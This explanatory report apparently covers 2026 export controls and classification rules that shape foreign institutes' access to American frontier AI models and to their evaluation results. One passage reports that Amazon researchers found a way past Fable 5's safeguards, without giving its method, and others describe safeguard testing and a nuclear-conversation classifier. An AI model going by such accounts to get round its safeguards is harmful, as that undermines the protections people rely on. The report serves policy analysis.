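The United States coordinates its biological controls with the Australia Group, whose members agree on common rules for materials and know-how that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. American rules generally require a licence to export technology for producing listed pathogens, except to member countries. Canada, Britain and Japan are members. Kenya and Singapore belong to the International Network but are not on BIS's list of Australia Group countries, so the nonprofit could probably send its answers to Canada without a licence but would need one for Kenya.

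ACE would not help, since it covers only hacking and network surveillance items. If a Kenyan virologist on a temporary visa joined the nonprofit in California, showing that person the sensitive answers would be a deemed export to Kenya, which ACE would not cover either. ACE would, however, allow a Kenyan hacking specialist in the same office to read the hacking notes.

The nonprofit could send the questions without the answers, which would probably need no licence if the questions reveal no controlled information. But the Kenyans would then need their own virologists to mark Heron's replies. The nonprofit could instead run the test itself and send only the score, but then the Kenyans would have to trust the score.

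### Model weights and remote access

For a while, model weights had their own list entry. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to GAO, required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The entry for weights, 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a law firm, it excluded open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. Heron might therefore have been on the list in March and off it in June if someone had released a stronger open model in between.

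The control had little practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The control remained in the regulations. GAO later found that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule can itself be a rule subject to congressional review, and the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking whether their weights were covered. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that BIS has since formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. If the repeal was complete, weights no longer have their own entry, though the argument about a model trained for hacking would remain.

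A new rule on remote access came into force on 19 November 2026, but it covers chips, not models. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop customers from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to firms headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule does not affect a Canadian who questions Heron from Ottawa.

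The change may affect Singapore's institute, however. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The institute would probably need a licence to get its own chips for testing, while a qualifying American cloud company could install the same chips nearby without one.

Congress has considered going further. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would give Commerce explicit power over remote access to export-controlled items. The older guidance was based on the assumption that Commerce lacked this power. As of early December, it was unclear whether the bill would become law. Two members of Congress introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report customers they suspect of misuse,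 according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### Can a model's answer be an export?

If someone in Ottawa gets an explanation from Heron of how to evade a particular defence, it is unclear whether the company has exported anything. The definition of technology covers written information in any form, with no exception for machine-generated text. On this reading, the explanation is an export, just as an email from one of the company's engineers would be.

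The case against starts from the view that the EAR do not control services. The company sells the use of a program on its own servers, and it can't check each answer against the control list before the customer reads it. Much of what Heron writes will also repeat public information, but a model can combine public facts into something useful that nobody has published.

The American government went beyond both positions in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which treated access to the models as an export whatever the user asked. Mayer Brown called this novel, and noted that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The theory is hard to fit to the ordinary rules, because someone who can only send questions and read answers receives neither weights nor source code, and may never ask Heron for anything sensitive.

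The narrower claim, that a particular answer can be controlled technology, fits the regulations better but would be much harder to enforce, because somebody would have to examine the answers. White-box access is different because an evaluator who can inspect Heron's weights may well receive technology or software in the ordinary sense, even if the weights never leave the company's servers.

### Britain and the European Union

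British and EU law use much the same Wassenaar entries for hacking tools, including the carve-outs for repairing flaws and responding to attacks, but neither has a general deemed export rule. So a Chinese engineer at AISI can read a British colleague's notes on writing exploits without this counting as an export, although emailing the notes to Washington would count. Britain does restrict transfers within the country if the sender knows that the information is for weapons of mass destruction abroad, which could matter for a set of biology questions.

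Most listed items can move freely between EU member states, but Britain has been outside that arrangement since Brexit. General licences cover most listed exports from Britain or the EU to the United States, Canada and Japan, so exporters usually only have to register and follow the licence conditions.

Researchers in Britain get less protection before publication than those in America. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?* (2022), from an association of export control staff at British universities, warns that planning to publish a paper does not put its data in the public domain. Sending controlled data abroad before publication may therefore break the law, even if the recipient is a co-author. The Netherlands once required an export licence for a scientific paper on influenza.

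The research exemption in Britain and the EU also differs from the American one. It covers "basic scientific research", which the Wassenaar countries define as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical aim. AI evaluations nearly always have a practical aim, such as deciding whether a model is safe to release, so they would be hard to exempt in Britain even if the evaluator were completely free to publish. In the United States, freedom to publish is the main requirement.

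American law also applies to American items abroad. If AISI received Heron's elicitation software from California and wanted to pass it to Singapore, it would have to satisfy the EAR's rules on "reexports" as well as British law. Those rules also cover deemed reexports, so they could apply even when AISI showed listed American source code to one of its own foreign engineers in London. ACE would permit this for most nationalities, but AISI would still have to know which parts of the software came from America.

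## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access to AI models in 2026?

Until June 2026, an evaluator in London could query an American AI model over the internet without anyone needing an export licence. A letter from the Commerce Department then ended that for two Anthropic models. Over the next four months, foreign testers' access depended on orders that Anthropic had to obey, requests that it could in principle refuse, and its own decisions, which it never fully explained.

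| Date (2026) | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person can use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Binding order |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for everyone | Company's way of complying |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts chosen partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Change to the order |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order, and Fable 5 returns the next day | End of the order |
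| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | Company decision, perhaps under pressure |
| Reported 24 September | A White House office asks OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test first | Request |
| Reported 11 October | The administration drops the request | End of the request |

### The June order

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has safeguards that block most hacking work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to vetted users.

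The US and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. AISI was among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of the blocked capabilities.

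Security researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way past the safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary. After about 24 hours of frantic activity, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and did so by disabling both models for everyone.

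AISI was still evaluating the models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). An interrupted evaluation can be worse than none. If the engineers had lost access to Heron before they finished elicitation, they would have had a score of 14 out of 40 and no sign that the model could reach 26.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

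Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and the list of trusted organisations, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos was the more dangerous model, but it was exempted first, apparently because it was going to a short list of known users while Fable was going to the public. Everyone on the list was American, as Chatham House points out, so the exemption did not help AISI or any other foreign institute.

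On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model and said this covered deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic said it was working with the US government on testing models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

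Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had restored Mythos to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about international partners. No order now prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to a foreign institute, but the company was still waiting for Washington's agreement.

The shutdown may have made a similar order easier to impose. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, an order would disrupt American customers much less, and they would have less reason to complain. Their complaints probably helped end this shutdown after 18 days, so with fewer of them, foreign evaluators could lose access for longer while Americans kept working.

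### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce can send these letters privately and with immediate effect. It has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

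Commerce claimed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation, § 744.22, lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Both grounds depend on an export taking place. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the traditional view that remote use is not an export. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it reveals nothing.

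The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copied its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can produce a working copy, unlimited access comes close to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet releasing object code is not a deemed export.

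That response seems right to me as a reading of the rules, but the policy worry is real.

Distillation also requires many queries, which a company can detect and cut off. The risk of distillation is a reason to limit bulk users, but a poor reason to refuse an evaluator who runs 40 hacking tasks with the company's knowledge.

Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, based on the narrower claim that particular answers can be controlled technology. If Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers, blocking all foreign users might be justified as a precaution. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build.

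Rozenshtein's argument also depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up only a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic (2026) later reported that other models could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners gave little protection against this technique. The company still trained a new filter to block it.

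The military-intelligence regulation is a particularly poor fit for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to extend the rule to every foreign person regardless of country. Commerce could argue that a ban on Russians alone would be useless because a Russian agent can open an account in Paris under a false name. That is a fair point about a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't explain why AISI, whose identity was not in doubt, should need a licence. The power over emerging technology isn't tied to particular countries, so it is a better basis for a worldwide rule, if access counts as an export at all.

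Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, has programmers in Canada who lost access to Fable. Legion sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to strike down the order. Rasser thinks Legion's most important argument is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Legion also cites a law that protects "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers, although Commerce had not claimed to be using those powers.

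Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling in the case appears to be public, and a judge could well dismiss it as moot, which would leave undecided whether access to a model can count as an export. Anthropic's own lawsuits concern a separate matter, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The company lost one in an appeals court on 25 September, and another was still under way in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

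### Britain's lost place in the queue

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving AISI access, although no export control applied to the model. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

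Anthropic gave no reason for its decision. At the launch it said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. AISI had published awkward findings about Mythos 5 in July, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company has not linked them to the decision.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

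The companies could legally have refused. But the same administration had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. A developer may feel it has to comply with a request if it expects an order after refusing.

The date of the office's first request is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, but the launch came more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The official's claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its release in early September, though the Americans may have already finished with it.

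AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and waiting for an American review could easily use up that much time. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which all came out on 22 September. AISI could presumably use those models after launch, like any other customer, but only with their safeguards on, and too late for anyone to fix a problem before people start using them.

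The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher attributes the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters saw it as a sign that America was softening its attitude to international safety work. But Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, so the change may simply have been a favour to one ally. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which it described in its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

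### Europe's longer wait

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April and shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and repair flaws in their own systems. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. By 1 June Anthropic had decided to let the agency join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), but the export order came before testing could begin.

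ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after a delay of more than three months. The order accounts for only 18 days of that delay. By the time testing began, Glasswing partners in the United States had Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Neither Anthropic nor the European Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so it is unclear how comparable its results will be with anyone else's.

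ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The comparison with Anthropic makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because Astra was already public and Anthropic has never made Mythos 5 generally available. It still suggests that a developer's own policy can matter as much as Washington's.

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, a legal power that Britain lacks, and it said it would seek access if necessary. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks later, though the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. If the Commission formally demanded access, the developer would still need an American export licence. If the US Commerce Department banned what the Commission required, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or perhaps leave the European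 market.

### Should American agencies go first?

The administration gave much the same reason in June and September. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios in June that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A model that finds unknown flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so there is a case for letting defenders use it first. Every extra organisation with access is also another target for spies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, has said that the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Theft is therefore a serious worry, but keeping AISI out does not fix the companies' own security.

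The June order may not have been aimed at allies. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether or not it was a sensible security measure. Transformer suspects that the government wanted to stop Fable for everyone, including Americans, and chose export controls because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. If so, AISI lost access because the government had no better law to use, and distrust of Britain had little to do with it.

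The September request is harder to defend, because it singled out a trusted tester. American and British networks run much of the same software, so when AISI reports a flaw to its maker, the repair protects both countries. CAISI, the American institute, also has far fewer resources than AISI. According to Rasser, it has about 30 staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024, roughly a tenth of what AISI spends. It has still carried out more than 40 evaluations, and its cleared staff may know about threats that the British don't. But if only one institute has time to test a model before release, the request ensured that the smaller one would do it. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

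The June order may also do longer-term harm. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that it did damage similar to that of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, because it treated allies as adversaries. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when those leaks became public. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called the order another "wake-up call" for Europe.

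Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that export controls could be justified if a powerful hacking model's safeguards failed, but they expect such controls to push other countries towards Chinese models. They treat the release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as a response to it. A company can't train a model overnight, so the order probably affected the marketing more than the release. Still, a foreign institute that can download GLM-5.2 can test it without asking Washington or the developer, which it could not do with Mythos.

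### Access without a right to it

AISI's access to unreleased models is voluntary, and critics drew different lessons from how easily it lost that access. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain should stop building its AI strategy around AISI. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

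Mandatory testing would give Britain some leverage over models that companies want to sell there. It would give Britain much less leverage over a model like Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners and could keep out of Britain. A British law also couldn't make it legal for an American company to defy an export order.

The University of Surrey (2026) recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. This addresses the 2026 problem more directly, because a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden Lutnick's letter. A guarantee would still depend on the White House honoring it, which is uncertain because the White House changed its position on Mythos 5 three times in June.

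Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with fixed deadlines, written findings and milder remedies than a shutdown, such as extra monitoring or narrower access. Allied governments could then agree to recognise one another's security evaluations. That would give Washington a reason to let AISI test early, because American officials could use the results. Rasser concedes that many allies are already trying to depend less on the United States, so they would need persuading.

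Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change: BIS could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that developers and foreign testers would know in advance when they needed a licence. That might have prevented the confusion in June, but it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because no export rule was blocking that access.

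## What does classification keep from foreign evaluators?

By December 2026 AISI was again testing American models before their release. But access to a model doesn't include what American agencies have already learned about it, and since June the US government has kept most of those findings to itself. Only the government that classified a finding can release it.

### How a finding becomes secret

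Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an authorised official classifies information by deciding that its disclosure could harm national security. Information is confidential if disclosure could cause damage, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. METR's results therefore don't become classified just because they are alarming, as long as METR used no government secrets and wasn't working for the government.

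Most classified documents are classified because they repeat information that was already secret. Anyone who copies a secret into a new document has to classify that document too. The Heron task with a weak point taken from an intelligence report would therefore be classified, and so would any page of transcript that revealed the weak point. Officials can also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that they don't reveal separately. A table of Heron's scores on 40 kinds of attack might qualify, because it would show which attacks the government had thought to test.

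### Getting a secret to an ally

Even the highest clearance from an ally's government, such as Canada's, is not enough to read an American secret. Intelligence documents also carry markings that show which foreigners may see them. The strictest common marking is NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals". The US Defense Department (DoD) defines it as intelligence that may not go in any form to foreign governments, international organisations or coalition partners unless a disclosure official approves.

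NOFORN restricts immigrants more than export law does, because it excludes even green-card holders, according to DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*. The marking can also apply to some unclassified material, including intelligence, so an unclassified Heron transcript that contained intelligence could be off limits to foreign colleagues.

Under the same guidance, staff should first consider a "releasable to" marking, which names the countries that may have the document. ODNI's *ICPG 710.2/403.5*, a rule from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, prohibits release to any foreign body outside the marking unless the agency that produced the information consents. Canada could receive a page marked for the United States and Canada, but could not forward it to Britain without that consent.

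Agencies can restrict sharing further with a marking called ORCON, for "originator controlled". According to ODNI's *ICPG 710.1*, it lets the originator know about, supervise and control the information's distribution. An ally named on an ORCON document gets the original copy but has to ask before passing it on. If Canada's eavesdropping agency received the Heron findings this way, it would probably need American permission to show them to Canada's AI institute.

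One evaluation report may draw on secrets from several agencies, and each agency can refuse to share its own. Some of those secrets may come from foreign governments. If the weak point in the Heron task came from British intelligence, the Americans would need British consent to show it to the Canadians.

Before sharing classified information, two governments normally need an agreement in which the recipient promises to protect it, use it only for the agreed purpose and not pass it on. The United States has such agreements with Britain, Canada and many other countries, and signed one with the EU in 2007. These agreements permit sharing but don't require it. DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's university for security cooperation, teaches that even after officials confirm that a recipient is eligible for access, they may still weigh national security and foreign policy before approving a transfer.

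The recipient also needs cleared staff and secure computers. The EU AI Office did not list a security clearance among the conditions for its 2027 posts, so the EU could have a valid agreement with the United States but few model evaluators allowed to open the file.

### Nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, without any official having to review it and decide that it is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on making the plutonium and enriched uranium for them, unless the government has declassified it. Congress set up this system in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Under the ordinary rules, a scientist could have spread a dangerous idea before anyone classified it.

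It is unclear how far this "born secret" rule binds people who have never had access to secret information. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. Then a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The same question arises if an evaluator without a clearance asks Heron for a nuclear bomb design and gets a good one. The answer may be Restricted Data, even though nobody at the company or the evaluator has ever had access to any.

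The 1946 law cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957. The next year Congress allowed the US to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves, and the two governments signed the US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement. The agreement lets them exchange designs, but neither may pass on what it receives without the other's consent. Other NATO members, including Canada, get much less information, mainly for planning and training.

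Under the agreement, British and American weapons scientists could lawfully discuss whether Heron's advice on bombs is sound, but Canadian and Japanese evaluators could not join them. The agreement gives AISI itself no rights, and it doesn't cover hacking or biology.

### A filter built from secret knowledge

Secret knowledge can still go into a product that people without a clearance can use. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give dangerous nuclear information. The tests ran in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The setting presumably had to be so secure because an expert's question about a weapon can reveal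 a secret even if the model's answer is useless.

NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. NNSA knew what a worrying conversation looks like but had to keep some of that knowledge classified, while Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users behind its millions of real conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* calls working within these two constraints the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work.

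Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations, so Anthropic didn't have to share any user's conversation and NNSA didn't have to explain how a bomb works. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a year of testing had given NNSA a list of indicators that a conversation might concern weapons development. NNSA gave Anthropic the list and some example prompts. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of test cases, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly.

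The classifier was 96% accurate, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the developers validated it on more than 300 invented prompts. If the figure comes from those prompts, the classifier got about a dozen wrong. The result is encouraging but doesn't show how well the classifier would work in real use, where nearly everyone asking about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or just curious. A filter that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless conversations would raise 10,000 false alarms per million. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* says that early data from real traffic suggested the classifier worked well. The company also planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

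A filter like this protects Canadians as much as Americans, and Canada's institute can test it with its own questions. But the Canadians can't tell whether NNSA left a dangerous subject off the list, because they would need the secrets the list was designed to protect. British weapons scientists could check more, because they have their own secrets to compare with the list.

The method suits nuclear weapons partly because the basic designs are decades old, so a list of warning signs should stay useful for years. A similar list for hacking would go out of date much faster. The method also produced a safeguard, but most foreign evaluators want a measurement from the Americans.

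### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the development of "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. Section 3 of his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three bodies 60 days to develop it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes; and CISA, which defends civilian networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, but did not have to let it run any part of the process.

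The process also sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order states that it does not make licensing mandatory.

The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Section 3 doesn't mention allied governments or clearly say who decides what is appropriate. A foreign institute might count as a group of researchers, but the Americans don't have to treat it as one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model either. If Heron went through this process, the 40 tasks, the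 warning line of 20 and the score of 26 could all be secret. The Canadians might not suspect that Heron had crossed the line until its maker released it only to selected partners.

### CAISI stops reporting results

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

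An instruction not to publish findings does not classify them. CAISI's unclassified findings stayed unclassified in June, so although the public lost all access to them, the centre could presumably still show them to a foreign colleague in private if its superiors agreed.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public work on security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. DeepSeek is a good example for his case because anyone, including the Chinese government, can download and test its models, so withholding the results protects very little.

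The centre was also losing control of its own affairs. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in, as ABC News reports. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. To see a test result, a foreign institute may now need approval from the office that stopped the public reports.

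In November CAISSI, as it was by then called, was still not publishing its assessments of models, but it did publish guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). The centre has also released advice on handling incidents during model training and testing, according to NIST. Canada's institute can therefore read how the Americans think an uplift test should work, but it can't compare its own results with theirs.

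### The unpublished framework

The administration also finished its voluntary framework for developers around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply.

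Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that it also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

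Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small AI news site, describes the government's index of the records, which total 60 pages. The White House withheld every page on 30 October. One record is the seven-page framework, and another is a draft executive order. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. Those messages would probably interest allies most, since they should show whether the trusted partners include any foreign body. The government says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

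The government also claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a phrase that doesn't quite match any of the three classification levels. White House staff had gone over the framework with companies in August, so presumably the attendees either had clearances or saw an unclassified version. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

### Is the secrecy worth it?

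In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order as a whole but gives the best reason for a classified benchmark, which is that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If a foreign intelligence service learned which kinds of attack the Americans test for, it could put its effort into others.

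Results can be dangerous too, as the code-breaking scare of late 2026 showed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. This stayed secret for months. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, and three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

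Every hostile code-breaker learned from the warning that the weaknesses exist. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, notes that the warning also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Defenders could act on the finding without knowing the mathematics behind it. This is a reason to publish short verdicts even when the details have to stay secret, though the right moment may be hard to choose. It isn't public whether the NSA warned allied governments before December.

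According to the same report, the NSA is now considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking research, and seeing any significant finding first. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. American clearances normally require citizenship, so a clearance rule would remove many foreign researchers from this work at private companies. Evaluators abroad would probably learn of a discovery only after the NSA had finished with it.

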